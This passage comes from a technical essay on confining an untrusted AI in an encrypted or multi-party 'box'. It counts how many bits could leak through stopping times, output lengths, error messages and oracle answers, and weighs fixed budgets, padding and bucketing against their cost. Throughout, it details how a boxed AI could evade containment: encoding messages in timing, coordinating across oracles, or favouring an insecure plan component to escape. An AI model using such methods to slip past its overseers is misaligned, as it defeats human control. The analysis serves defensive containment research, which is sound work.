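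He gave no calculation for the figure of 256 bits, and said it would be interesting to know how much that many bits can communicate. They are enough for 32 characters of ordinary computer text, or 23 words from an agreed list of 2,048. He also said that he would not approve a project to build a superintelligence even if nobody planned to decrypt anything, so his figure may reflect general caution more than evidence about short messages.

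However, a commenter on Christiano's post suggested that a very short message leaves no room to argue persuasively or make art. This is convincing for one run of the example, since 14.6 bits is about three letters. It is less convincing for 1,000 runs, which could together carry about 300 words, because people sometimes change their minds after reading that much.

A short message can also have a large effect without persuading anyone. Many encryption keys are 256 bits long, so a message of that size could be the key to a much longer encrypted text. But the reader would already need to have that text and recognise the message as a key, which brings back the problem of a shared code. If people examine the bits thoroughly, as Terrisse's condition requires, they will make up for some of the missing code by trying many interpretations, but they will also find apparent messages in random noise.

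#### Sending a message through yes and no

Häggström examines a case with very little output per run in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (2018). An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. This one, which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed, answers yes or no and is reset after every answer. Häggström asks whether it could smuggle out a dangerous message over many answers. He concludes that this may be possible in principle, but it is unclear whether it would work in practice. Much depends on whether the oracle could hide that it was answering dishonestly.

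A sender that has to lie risks being caught, as a rough calculation shows. If a 256-bit message has nothing to do with the questions, the honest answer will match the next bit only about half the time, so an oracle that sent one bit per answer would have to give about 128 wrong answers. If the operator checked a random 5% of all answers, the chance of missing all 128 would be about 0.14%. A more careful sender could tell fewer lies by spreading the message over more questions.

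Stopping times and output lengths don't have this drawback for the sender. A stopping time is neither true nor false, so a system can answer every question correctly and still choose when to halt. Checking the answers is the operator's best defence against a dishonest oracle, but it doesn't detect a message in the timing.

### Short lists of answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) bases a safety design on keeping the number of possible outputs small. Its low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of answers that the operators have drawn up and believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only yes and no. For more general questions, the operators would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

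Nobody knows how long the shortest dangerous message is, so the general version depends on settling the same dispute about one bit and 256. A specific list is easier to defend, because someone can read every entry on it. The design also assumes that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. If the oracle chooses from 32 answers and the operator can also see which hour of the day it finished, the limit rises from 5 bits to about 9.6.

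Armstrong and O'Rourke also show why a safe list may not stay safe when the operators use it twice. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is safe by itself, but together they might form a 10-bit message that nobody has approved. If the operators can't check the first half until they have the second, the two oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message and both benefit when it works.

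They argue that the danger goes away if the operators can check each half, reward the oracle that produced it and shut that oracle down before starting the next. Each oracle can then either give the one correct half or fail, so it has two useful choices instead of 32. Each oracle must also care only about the reward for its own answer. If it cares about what happens later, it may accept a penalty now to help the next one.

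Even an answer chosen from a short list can change what it describes. If an oracle names the company whose shares will rise most, investors may buy those shares and make the prediction come true. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) also lists this effect among the basic problems with oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

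They use a simple model of 26 companies to show how large the effect can be. Once the public hears a prediction, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. Suppose a company would otherwise have made a profit of 6. A prediction of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. A prediction of 10.5 comes true, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An oracle optimising only for accuracy would therefore raise the profit by three quarters. Choosing which of the 26 companies to favour in this way takes only 4.7 bits.

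Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, doesn't limit the length of answers. Occasionally, and at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone and later rewards the oracle for the answer's accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it has nothing to gain from manipulating the readers. This design relies on the oracle's motives for safety, so it would fail if the operators were wrong about them. A limit on bits holds whatever the AI's motives are, but it guarantees less.

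### Building a long answer from one-bit runs

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano tried to get long answers from systems that could each send only one bit. The operator first asks for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on, using a new system each time. Each system must show its proof to a filter, which reports only whether the proof is valid. Once the filter accepts a proof, the operator asks for one of the same length beginning with 0, then continues one digit at a time.

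Suppose the shortest valid proofs are 0110 and 1011. If every system does its best, the operator learns that there is a proof beginning with 0, then that there is one beginning with 01, then one beginning with 011, and finally that 0110 is a proof. The procedure always ends with the proof that comes first in numerical order among the shortest ones the systems can find. No system has chosen it, so even a proof thousands of digits long would contain no message.

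The procedure needs about two questions per digit. Christiano also described a faster version that would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. It adds random conditions, each ruling out about half of the remaining proofs, until only one is left. The filter can then release that proof in full, because no other proof would pass.

This assumes that no system fails on purpose. In the small example, the systems can steer the operator to 1011 if just one pretends it can't find a proof beginning with 0. Christiano withdrew the scheme because separate systems might coordinate in this way by predicting one another's choices.

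Splitting an answer into one-bit runs therefore doesn't reduce what a coordinated group of systems can send. They can still pick any valid proof, just as a single system could if the operator asked for the whole proof at once. The method helps only if the systems don't coordinate, and the operator can't tell whether they do by counting bits.

### What the reader does with a bit

A limit in bits doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A single bit is very dangerous if the operator has promised to release the system when a lamp comes on, but harmless if the lamp only decides which of two harmless books to print.

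A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), a post about getting good enough answers from an untrusted AI, imagined asking such an AI for a plan to cure cancer. The plan needs a database program, and there are two respectable options, one of which is more often left insecure. By always picking that one, the AI makes its escape much more likely. Another commenter replied that a one-bit limit would not give the AI this freedom, because the AI could only choose between two complete plans and could not write a long plan and alter the detail that mattered most. The post's author agreed.

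They are right about the count, since an AI that can choose which detail to alter has many more than two plans available. But the database example shows that even a choice between two plans can be dangerous if the plans differ in a critical detail and the operator carries out whichever one arrives.

The operator can also count their own possible responses instead of the possible views. In the example with 25,600 views, if the operator only ever uses the checked answer or throws it away, and never reacts to the stopping time or the length, the system has only one bit of control over what the operator does. The view could still carry 14.6 bits to anyone else who saw it. The one-bit limit holds only if the operator follows this rule even when the timing looks interesting.

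Christiano argued for allowing one bit because people can consider both outcomes in advance and make sure they are content with either. The same approach can work for slightly larger channels. One person spending a minute on each view could consider all 25,600 in about 11 working weeks. But 18 runs in a row have about 2²⁶⁴ possible outcomes, which nobody could go through. The 11 weeks of work would be enough only if the operator responded to each run without considering the runs before it.

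## Running to the end of the budget and returning a fixed-size output

Stopping times, requests and output lengths carry information only because they can differ from one program to another. An operator can close all three channels by fixing these features before the run and decrypting nothing until it ends. Every run then uses as much computation as the longest one allowed, and some runs end without an answer.

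### The procedure

1. The operator publishes the step bound T, the output size L in bits, and the amount of memory the program may use.
2. The operator pads the boxed system's code to a standard size, encrypts it and sends it to the evaluator.
3. The evaluator runs the public interpreter for exactly T steps. Once the program has halted, every further step leaves its state as it was.
4. If the program crashes or runs out of memory, the interpreter puts it in the same halted state, with no answer.
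5. Nobody decrypts the halt flag during the run or after it, and the operator accepts no requests for more time.
6. After step T, a checking program with its own fixed number of steps tests the answer under encryption.
7. The evaluator copies the answer into a register of L encrypted bits, filling any unused space and cutting off whatever does not fit. If there is no answer, or the checker rejected it, the register holds only zeros.
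8. The operator decrypts the register once and destroys the boxed system.

The third step needs only the trick that the evaluator already uses for branches. If h is the hidden halt flag, the interpreter computes

new state = h × (old state) + (1 − h) × (result of the next instruction).

The toy interpreter's HALT instruction already works this way. Suppose we run the interpreter for four steps and return one bit, the flag multiplied by x. Program A (FLIP, then HALT) has x = 1 and a raised flag, so it returns 1. Program B (FLIP, then BACK) never halts, so it returns 0. A third program that halts at once with x = 0 also returns 0, so nobody outside can tell it from program B.

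For longer answers, the interpreter can mark the end of the text with a 1 and fill the rest with zeros. With L = 8, the answer 101 becomes 10110000, and an empty answer becomes 10000000. A ten-bit answer loses its last three bits, because the marker takes one of the eight places. If the program runs out of time or crashes, the interpreter returns 00000000. Each of the 256 possible register values therefore stands for exactly one result, either one of the 255 strings of up to seven bits or a failure. The interpreter must do the filling itself, because a program that chose its own padding could write a message there.

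A power cut or a faulty disk can also interrupt the run, but this is harmless because the hidden program cannot influence it. The evaluator can restart from the last stored ciphertexts and tell everyone about the delay.

An encrypted computation needs a fixed output size anyway. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, gives the example of someone who asks a cloud service for all their encrypted files that contain certain keywords. The service turns the request into a circuit, which has a fixed number of output wires, so the user must say in advance how much data to return, for instance one megabyte. The circuit cuts off any matching data beyond that size and fills any unused space with zeros. Gentry calls this unavoidable, because the service could choose a better size only if it already knew something about how the request relates to the data.

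He makes the same argument about inputs. A service that skipped half of the encrypted files would reveal that those files did not matter to the result. A user willing to reveal that the relevant files lie in a certain 1% of the data can cut the work by a factor of 100. Fixing T and L rules out revealing information to reduce computation in this way.

### Why only the decrypted bits get out

Take two programs, P and Q, that leave the same L bits in the register. An observer who cannot break the encryption sees the same thing in both cases:

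- Before the run, the observer sees the published limits and a block of ciphertext of the standard size.
- During the run, the evaluator carries out the same operations in the same order T times, so the run takes equally long, apart from delays that have nothing to do with the hidden values.
- The evaluator and the operator exchange no messages until the last step is over.
- At the end, the observer sees L ciphertexts and then the same L decrypted bits.

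The two runs differ only in their encrypted contents, so the view V(P) depends on P only through the decrypted bits. This is noninterference with an exception for the output. There are 2ᴸ possible outputs, so by the counting rule at most L bits leave the box. If the operator decrypts only a pass-or-fail result, the limit is one bit.

A long register is also limited to one bit if only one answer can pass the check, as in Christiano's scheme. But his operator decrypts the verdict first and decrypts the answer only if the verdict is yes, so anyone who can see whether a second decryption happens learns the verdict. Clearing the register after a failed check lets the operator decrypt both at once, which looks the same from outside whatever the verdict.

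The argument requires the encryption to stay secure against people who see some decrypted results, which is the stronger of the two definitions discussed earlier. It also requires the machine with the key to keep only the decrypted bits and discard everything else it computes. In the toy scheme with the key 101, the ciphertexts 5,760 and 14,650 both decrypt to 1 but leave remainders of 3 and 5. A remainder depends partly on the computation that produced it, so a log of remainders could hold more than L bits.

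### What each rule prevents

If a run lasts one day and the operator decrypts only a pass or a fail, the full procedure limits the leak to one bit. The table gives the limit when the operator relaxes a single rule.

| Change to the procedure | Possible views | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a crash, a lack of memory and a timeout apart from a wrong answer | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Check the halt flag every hour and stop when it is raised | 24 × 2 + 1 = 49 | 5.6 bits |
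| Return only the characters written, up to 1,024, still encrypted | 1,025 × 2 = 2,050 | 11 bits |
| Let a crash end the run, visible to the second | 86,400 + 2 = 86,402 | 16.4 bits |
| Decrypt the checker's verdict every hour while the run goes on | 2²⁴ | 24 bits |
| Grant up to ten requests, each for one of eight amounts | about 2.5 billion | 31.2 bits |

Error messages can leak information, though they look like the most harmless item on the list and are the one programmers would miss most. Allowing five kinds of result more than doubles the leak, even if every run lasts the full day. If a crash also ends the run, the program can send a message by choosing the second at which it crashes, just as it could by choosing when to halt.

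Freezing the halted state is the only rule that protects the answer rather than secrecy. Without it, the view would have the same form, but a program that kept computing might overwrite its answer before step T.

Publishing the limits beforehand mainly guards against leaks to outsiders. If an operator reads the result of one run and then picks one of eight budgets for the next, anyone who can see how long the machine runs may learn up to three bits about the first result.

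### The price of the worst case

Suppose that 99% of jobs need one hour and 1% need 100 hours, and nobody can tell in advance which are which. For 100 jobs, the operator has these choices:

| Policy | Machine-hours | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop each job when it finishes | 199 | 100 |
| Run every job for 100 hours | 10,000 | 100 |
| Run every job for one hour | 100 | 99 |

A budget that covers every job uses about 50 times as many hours as stopping on time. Nearly all of those hours go to getting the hundredth answer, which takes 9,900 extra hours. An operator who can do without that answer can set a shorter budget, which uses about half the hours of stopping on time and still reveals nothing through the timing. Fixed budgets therefore add a lot of computing time mainly for operators who need every answer, or who have one problem and no idea how hard it is.

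The gap between typical and worst cases can be much wider than in this example. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. It is fast on most practical problems, but on rare ones its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They argue that even if encryption added no computation, always running for the worst-case time could make such a computation prohibitively slow.

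They designed a variant of FHE that avoids this cost by revealing the running time. In outline, the key holder prepares a series of keys. The first lets the evaluator run the program for two steps, the next for four, then eight, and so on up to a maximum. Each attempt produces either the program's result or a sign that the program has not finished, and the evaluator stops at the first success. A program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds on the attempt with 1,024, and all the attempts together take 2,046 steps. The evaluator learns the running time to within a factor of two.

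Goldwasser and colleagues accept this leak because, for many programs, the running time reveals nothing harmful. They also saw that an evaluator who could run any program on the hidden data could learn all of it by reading the data as a number, running a program that loops for that many steps, and timing it. Their scheme therefore binds the program and the data together in one encrypted package, so that the evaluator cannot choose the program.

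That precaution does not help with a boxed AI, because the program in the package is the AI itself, and it can loop for any number of steps to send a message through its running time.

The scheme also rests on less familiar assumptions than ordinary FHE does. One is that a message can be encrypted with a puzzle so that anyone who can read the message must know a solution. Goldwasser and colleagues support this assumption with a proof in an idealised model, where attackers can use the underlying mathematical operations only as a black box. An operator who adopted the scheme would save computing time, but would reopen the timing channel and depend on cryptography with weaker support.

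### How much slower encrypted computation is

The slowdown from the fixed budget multiplies the slowdown from encryption, so the total running time depends heavily on the speed of encrypted computation. Kun's figure of a millisecond per logic gate is at the fast end. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026) uses a published figure of about 13 milliseconds for TFHE, a scheme designed for logic circuits. The earlier example, a million interpreter steps of 10,000 gates each, takes 116 days at Kun's figure and about four years at the TFHE figure.

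Ordinary programming operations take many gates. In TFHE, the refreshing step that keeps the hidden remainders small takes nearly all the time. Taşel and Çiftci (2026), in *ComputeFHE*, counted these refreshes for a library that lets programmers write encrypted programs in a familiar style. The times below assume that each refresh takes as long as one gate.

| Operation on 32-bit numbers | Refreshes | At 1 ms each | At 13 ms each |
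|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 63 | 0.06 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Multiply | 1,458 | 1.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Divide | 4,064 | 4.1 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Read one entry from a list of 1,000 without revealing which | about 39,400 | 39 seconds | 8.5 minutes |

These counts are for the library's improved circuits. Its standard ones need at least about twice as many refreshes for the same arithmetic. The last row is the biggest problem for a boxed AI, because a general-purpose program reads its memory constantly, and the number of refreshes grows with the length of the list.

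Neural networks suit encryption better, since they mostly repeat the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. A different scheme, CKKS, handles thousands of approximate numbers in one ciphertext. *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares published times for four small image-recognition networks. Under encryption, on a single processor thread, the networks took 301 to 1,447 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 to 45.6 milliseconds without encryption. Encryption slowed them by a factor of about 32,000 at best and 286,000 at worst.

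Better software and graphics processors have brought the times down quickly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, in 24.6 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. Llama-3-8B, a larger model, took 94.5 seconds to process a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens on one H100 processor and 25.3 seconds on eight, not counting the time to generate a reply.

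Those tests were also less demanding than running a boxed AI would be. They encrypt the user's text but leave the model's weights readable, so many of the multiplications take less computation. An operator who wants to hide the boxed system has to encrypt the weights too. Memory is another obstacle. *Rosemary* (2026) estimates that FHE takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much memory, and that Llama-3-8B can need about 112 terabytes. Without encryption, its eight billion weights fit in 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

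Special chips could bring larger gains. Intel's Heracles chip ran seven key operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as an ordinary processor, according to Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026), which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Kim and colleagues' proposed chip design would cut the slowdown for the four image networks to between 4.7 and 31.6 times. For the general-purpose kind of encrypted program, *Towards a Functionally Complete and Parameterizable TFHE Processor* (Reyes Häusler, Ott and colleagues, 2025) reports 240% to 480% more refreshes per second than the best earlier design for reprogrammable chips.

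The most impressive of these ratios make encryption look better than it is, because they compare a special chip processing encrypted data with an ordinary processor handling unencrypted data. Developers run unencrypted AI on special chips too, and the gap would be far wider if the comparison used those.

The post *FHE can't save us* argues from this kind of comparison. It gives a slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, which several breakthroughs might reduce to between 10 and 100. Even then, it argues, a laboratory would not multiply its largest expense by ten to box an AI, and hardware for ordinary AI would improve in the meantime. Its estimate fits the measurements from 2025 and 2026. But the post is about encrypting an entire development process, including training, which takes vastly more computation than running a finished system on one problem, so its conclusion is much stronger for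 that use than for a single valuable proof.

A program with a budget of 100 ordinary hours would need 42 days at a slowdown of 10 and about 340 years at a slowdown of 30,000. An operator might wait 42 days for an important answer. At a slowdown of 30,000, only very short budgets are usable, because even one ordinary minute becomes about three weeks.

### Dividing the box among three computers

Terrisse, whose quantum box failed because its ciphertexts revealed the program's loops, proposed a different way to avoid the overhead in July 2026. His new design replaces homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, a method from the 1980s that lets several parties compute a result together without any of them being able to read the data.

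The method splits each secret number into shares. To hide the number 5, the operator picks a random line that passes through 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x. Alice receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 8. Bob receives 11 and Charlie 14. Any two of them could draw the line and read off the 5, but one point alone fits a line through any number at all. (The real method uses a finite set of numbers, so that each possible secret remains exactly as likely as before.)

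The parties can also compute with their shares. Suppose a second secret, 2, lies on the line 2 + 4x, which gives the shares 6, 10 and 14. If each party adds its two shares, the results are 14, 21 and 28, which lie on a line through 7, the sum of the secrets. If each party multiplies its shares instead, the results are 48, 110 and 196, which lie on a parabola through 10, the product. A parabola takes three points to determine, so the method needs three parties, and they must exchange messages to turn the parabola back into a line before they go on. No protocol of this kind can compute an AND with only two parties.

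Addition and multiplication are enough for any circuit, so three computers can run the public interpreter on a program that none of them can read. The secrecy does not depend on any unproven mathematical assumption, and unlimited computing power would not help one party to break it. It depends on trust instead:

- Each party follows the protocol and has its own source of random numbers.
- Each pair of parties has a channel that nobody else can read or alter.
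- No two parties combine what they hold.

If two of the three combined their shares, they could read the boxed system's code, its memory and anything it had written for them. Adding parties makes this harder, since two out of five could pool everything they have and still learn nothing. An operator choosing between the designs has to decide whether to rely on a mathematical assumption that has survived years of attack or on a promise by people or institutions not to collude.

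The parties do learn the interpreter, the size of the program's memory and the number of steps they run. In a footnote, Terrisse suggests hiding the true size and number of steps behind upper limits, which can be extremely high and are chosen in advance. The operator pads the memory, and the program stores its answer where extra steps won't overwrite it, so the parties need to know only the limits. Without this fixed budget, the three computers would reveal a stopping time as readily as one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that parties who talk to each other can easily avoid always running for the worst-case time by running for longer and longer periods until an answer appears, but with a boxed AI this would reopen the halting-time channel.

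Terrisse tested the method on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. His largest example was a pattern called Breeder 1 in the Game of Life, which can in principle carry out any computation. Each update took about a second, compared with a third of a second without the protocol. This threefold slowdown is thousands of times smaller than the slowdowns measured for FHE on ordinary processors.

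The factor of three in this comparison covers the secret sharing but not the overhead of turning an ordinary program into a fixed circuit, because a cellular automaton already does the same work at every step. The comparison also leaves out the overhead of keeping the computers apart, which a real box would need to do, because the demonstration kept all three sets of shares on one machine. Terrisse recommends a separation of at least a kilometre, because researchers have shown that signals from isolated computers can leak up to 87.5 metres away.

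Distance slows the run because the computers must send one message for each layer of AND gates. If an interpreter step has 100 such layers, signals between computers a kilometre apart travel for a third of a millisecond per step, so a million steps take at least five and a half minutes. With the computers on opposite sides of the Earth, the same run would take at least 49 days. Three governments that each wanted to hold a share on their own territory could therefore lose most of the speed advantage over the 116-day FHE example.

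*FHE can't save us* reaches the opposite conclusion about speed, estimating that multi-party computation makes an encrypted box about 100 times slower. But the post adds multi-party computation on top of FHE, to spread control of the keys among several institutions, while Terrisse uses it in place of FHE.

### What a fixed budget cannot do

The operator may set T too low, and no general method can prevent this. The result is a row of zeros, which looks the same whether the program ran out of steps, crashed or refused to answer. The operator cannot tell these cases apart without decrypting something the boxed system might have chosen, so the design rules out ordinary debugging. Engineers would have to find faults beforehand by running harmless programs unencrypted in the same interpreter.

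After a row of zeros, most people would want to try again with a larger budget. If the rerun depends on the result, the result works as a request for more time. Reruns stay within the design only if the operator decides on the number of runs and their budgets before the first one begins, and carries them all out even if the first succeeds. In the example with 100 jobs, a planned second run of 100 hours for every job would use even more computing time than giving each job 100 hours at the start.

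The decrypted answer also remains a channel. If the operator reads a mebibyte of text, the fixed budget helps very little, because hiding even a trillion possible stopping times removes only about 40 bits and leaves more than eight million. It helps most when the operator decrypts a single verdict, or an answer that had to be the only correct one, because a visible stopping time could then carry many times more information than the output. Outsiders who see the machine but not the answer could also read a visible stopping time, but they learn nothing from a run of fixed length until the operator acts on the result.

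## Cheaper measures that leak a bounded amount

An operator who lacks the computing time to run every job to the end of its budget can allow a few different views and count them to bound the leak. The choice of views matters because some save far more computing time per leaked bit than others.

### Looking less and less often

Take a budget of 8,192 hours, or about eleven months. An operator who reads the halt flag every hour has 8,193 possible views, so the run can carry 13 bits. Suppose the operator looks only after 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours and so on, doubling the time until the last look at 8,192 hours. That makes 14 looks and 15 views, and the limit falls to

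log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits.

A program that halts after 65 hours occupies the machine until the look at 128 hours. This is close to the worst case for a job that runs for more than an hour. Such a job always occupies the machine for less than twice the time it needs, because it was still running at the previous look, which came at half the time. A one-minute job occupies the machine for a full hour, so the first look should come at about the shortest time that a job is likely to need.

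Other spacings give other bargains:

| Each look comes at | Looks | Limit | Extra time after the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the previous one | 8 | 3.2 bits | less than 300% |
| 2 times | 14 | 3.9 bits | less than 100% |
| 1.5 times | 24 | 4.6 bits | less than 50% |
| 1.1 times | 96 | 6.6 bits | less than 10% |
| Every hour | 8,192 | 13.0 bits | less than an hour |

Cutting the largest possible waste from 100% to 10% therefore adds only 2.7 bits to the possible leak. Doubling the maximum budget to 16,384 hours adds one look to the doubling schedule, which adds only 0.09 bits, whereas with hourly looks it adds one bit.

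Goldwasser and colleagues' series of keys follows the same doubling pattern, but each attempt there starts from the beginning, whereas here the evaluator continues from the stored state.

The limit of 3.9 bits holds whatever the program does, but the time saving isn't guaranteed, because the program can delay halting until the last look. The operator should therefore be able to pay for all 8,192 hours.

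### Size classes for the output

The same idea works for lengths. The interpreter computes, under encryption, the smallest allowed size that fits the text. The operator decrypts only that size class, and the evaluator keeps that many ciphertexts and discards the rest. If the allowed sizes are powers of two up to one mebibyte (2²³ bits), there are 24 of them, and the length can carry 4.6 bits instead of 23. With the doubling schedule as well, there are at most 15 × 24 = 360 views, or 8.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for hourly looks and exact lengths.

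Padding a file to the next power of two can nearly double its size. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 17-gigabyte film that grows to 32 gigabytes. Padding to a multiple of a fixed block size is no better when file sizes vary widely. With one-megabyte blocks, a 512-byte message grows to about 2,000 times its size, while a 700-megabyte film gains so little padding that its size may still identify it.

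Their alternative, Padmé, rounds a length L up to a number with only a few significant binary digits:

1. Let E be log₂ L, rounded down.
2. Let S be the number of binary digits needed to write E, which is log₂ E, rounded down, plus 1.
3. Round L up to the next multiple of 2^(E − S).

For 1,100 bytes, E is 10 and S is 4, so the length goes up to the next multiple of 2⁶ = 64, which is 1,152. That adds 4.7%, whereas padding to the next power of two, 2,048, would add 86%.

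Padmé allows at most 2^S lengths between one power of two and the next, and S grows very slowly. For a maximum length M, the leak is of order log log M, as it is when padding to powers of two, though up to about twice as large. Padmé allows 396 sizes for lengths measured in bits up to one mebibyte, a leak of 8.6 bits. Doubling the maximum would add 32 sizes and increase the leak by 0.11 bits.

Nikitin and colleagues say the overhead is at most 12%. They also give a worst case of 11.1%, for 9 bytes padded to 10, but this is slightly too low, since their rule pads 129 bytes to 144, an increase of 11.6%. For long files, the overhead shrinks roughly as 1/(2 log₂ L). Just above one mebibyte, this approximation gives 2.5%, but the rule can add 3.1%.

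They tested the rule on several collections of real files. Padding reduced the share of files with a size unique within their collection from 83% to 3% for 56,000 Ubuntu software packages, and from 87% to 3% for 191,000 YouTube videos. It increased file size by only 3% on average. Nobody had chosen the sizes of these files to send a message, whereas a boxed system could pick any of the 396 sizes to do so.

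Padmé makes most sense for someone who stores many files of very different sizes. An operator who runs days of encrypted computation to get one output of at most a mebibyte would usually do better to pad it to the full mebibyte, so that its length leaks nothing.

### Predicting when each run will end

If every run follows its own doubling schedule, a thousand runs can carry a thousand times as much information as one. Predictive mitigation makes the total grow much more slowly. *Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) introduced the method, and the later *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) extends it to services that answer requests from many clients.

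A program called the mitigator stands between the service and everyone outside, and controls when outputs leave:

1. It predicts when each output will be ready, using only public information.
2. If an output is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time.
3. If an output is late, the prediction has failed. The mitigator switches to a slower schedule, for example one with twice the waiting time.
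4. It keeps to the slower schedule until the next failure.

While the predictions hold, the outputs appear at times anyone could have calculated in advance, so an observer learns something from the timing only when a prediction fails.

For a boxed AI, suppose there are 1,000 runs of at most 24 hours each. The operator predicts that the first will last one hour. If it has not halted by then, the prediction rises to 2 hours, then 4, 8, 16 and finally 24, when the run ends in any case. Each later run starts with the prediction that the previous run reached, so the prediction never goes down and can go up at most five times. There are about 8.5 trillion ways to place those increases among the 1,000 runs, so the series can carry up to 43 bits. A separate doubling schedule for each run would allow 2,585 bits, and a record of every run's length to the hour would allow 4,585.

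If the first job needs 20 hours and the other 999 need one hour each, every run lasts 24 hours, and the operator pays for 24,000 machine-hours instead of 1,019. A hostile system could cause this waste deliberately with a single slow run.

Zhang and colleagues soften the penalty by sorting requests into types, again from public information. A type that causes failures at first slows down only itself. After it has used up a fixed number of failures, l, its predictions depend on the failures of all types together. For M requests of R types, with a longest possible running time T, they prove that the timing leaks at most

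log₂(M + 1) × [(R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1] bits.

The number of requests appears only inside a logarithm, so raising it from 1,000 to a million just doubles the limit. For the 1,000 runs above, with one type and T equal to 24, the formula gives 56 bits, somewhat more than the exact count of 43.

To measure the slowdown, the researchers put a mitigator between a browser and real websites and loaded a page that takes 49 requests. When they sorted the requests into two types by website, the page took almost three times as long to load as it did without the mitigator. With seven types, based on website and kind of file, it took only about 30% longer than without the mitigator, and the limit on the leak was under 850 bits for 100,000 requests. Treating each of the 49 addresses as its own type made loading no faster and raised the limit.

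An overhead of 30% is probably too optimistic for a boxed AI, because hard problems vary more in how long they take than requests for pictures from one website. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) raises the same difficulty about predicting the workload of a whole virtual machine. It also objects that the method slows down harmless variation along with harmful variation. That matters less here, since a system that wants to signal can use any variation. An operator can still sort tasks into types, but must do so before the run and without asking the system how hard a task looks.

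### Why buckets protect a key better than they confine a sender

*A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (Köpf and Dürmuth, 2009) studies a related measure, in which a device that decrypts messages releases each result only at the end of one of a few fixed intervals, called buckets. An eavesdropper therefore learns the bucket but not the exact time. The doubling schedule is also a form of bucketing.

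The guarantee also requires blinding. The device multiplies each incoming message by a fresh random number before using its key, and removes the effect afterwards, so an attacker cannot choose or know the number the key operates on. The attacker can then learn about the key only from how many results fall in each bucket, not from the order of fast and slow results. With k buckets and n measurements, each bucket holds between 0 and n results, so there are at most (n + 1)^k combinations and the leak is at most k × log₂(n + 1) bits. For two buckets and 1,000 measurements, that limit is about 20 bits.

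*Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) tightened such bounds. It also proved that any public-key scheme that hides everything about a message from an ordinary eavesdropper still does so when the eavesdropper can time the scheme, if it uses both blinding and bucketing.

Neither assumption holds when the program itself is the sender. Unlike a decryption routine, a boxed system can choose its running time, and so which bucket each run ends in. Blinding doesn't help, because the system isn't reacting to a number that an outsider supplied. If the system knows which run it is in, it can also encode a message in the order of the buckets, so two buckets and 1,000 runs allow 1,000 bits instead of 20.

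*A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, by Terauchi and Antonopoulos, describes two programs that show how much the protection from bucketing depends on the program. One checks a password bit by bit and stops at the first mistake. Without bucketing, an attacker who times the program can find an n-bit password in n guesses, because each guess reveals at least one more correct bit. If the program answers only when it has checked half the password or all of it, nobody can be sure of finding a 128-bit password in fewer than about 2⁶⁴ guesses.

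The other program has two running times and always returns the same output. When someone sends it a number v, it runs quickly or slowly depending on bit v of the secret. The sender can therefore learn an n-bit secret in n requests, even though this program also has only two buckets. Nobody would write such a program by accident, but a boxed system that receives numbered tasks could behave this way.

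Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove that bucketing is enough if the ordinary output is secure and the running time does not depend on anything the attacker supplies.

Random variation in running times can also weaken bucketing. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior* (2018) points out that the early research assumed a given input always takes the same time. When the time varies, a job that finishes close to a boundary sometimes falls into the next bucket, and someone who repeats the job can estimate how close it is to the boundary. An operator can avoid this problem by checking the program after a fixed number of interpreter steps.

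*Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) looks for the most secure way to merge running times into buckets while keeping the extra delay below a limit. It shows that finding the best fixed rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and it offers a fast approximate method. It measures security as an average over the possible secrets, which suits a program that leaks by accident better than one that leaks deliberately.

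When the leak depends only on how many times the operator looks, even a rough knowledge of running times helps. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 jobs needed one hour and one needed 100 hours. An operator who checks each job once, after an hour, and lets unfinished jobs run to 100 hours gets all 100 answers in 199 machine-hours, the same total as stopping each job the moment it finishes. The stopping time then carries at most one bit per run.

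### Random delays and random padding

Instead of rounding, an operator could add a random delay to each run or a random number of blanks to each output. This works less well than rounding against a deliberate sender, because the sender can space its signals further apart than the noise can move them.

If the noise takes w possible values, two choices that differ by w can never look the same. Among the lengths from 0 to L, the sender can use 0, w, 2w and so on. However the noise is distributed, at least

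log₂(⌊L/w⌋ + 1) bits

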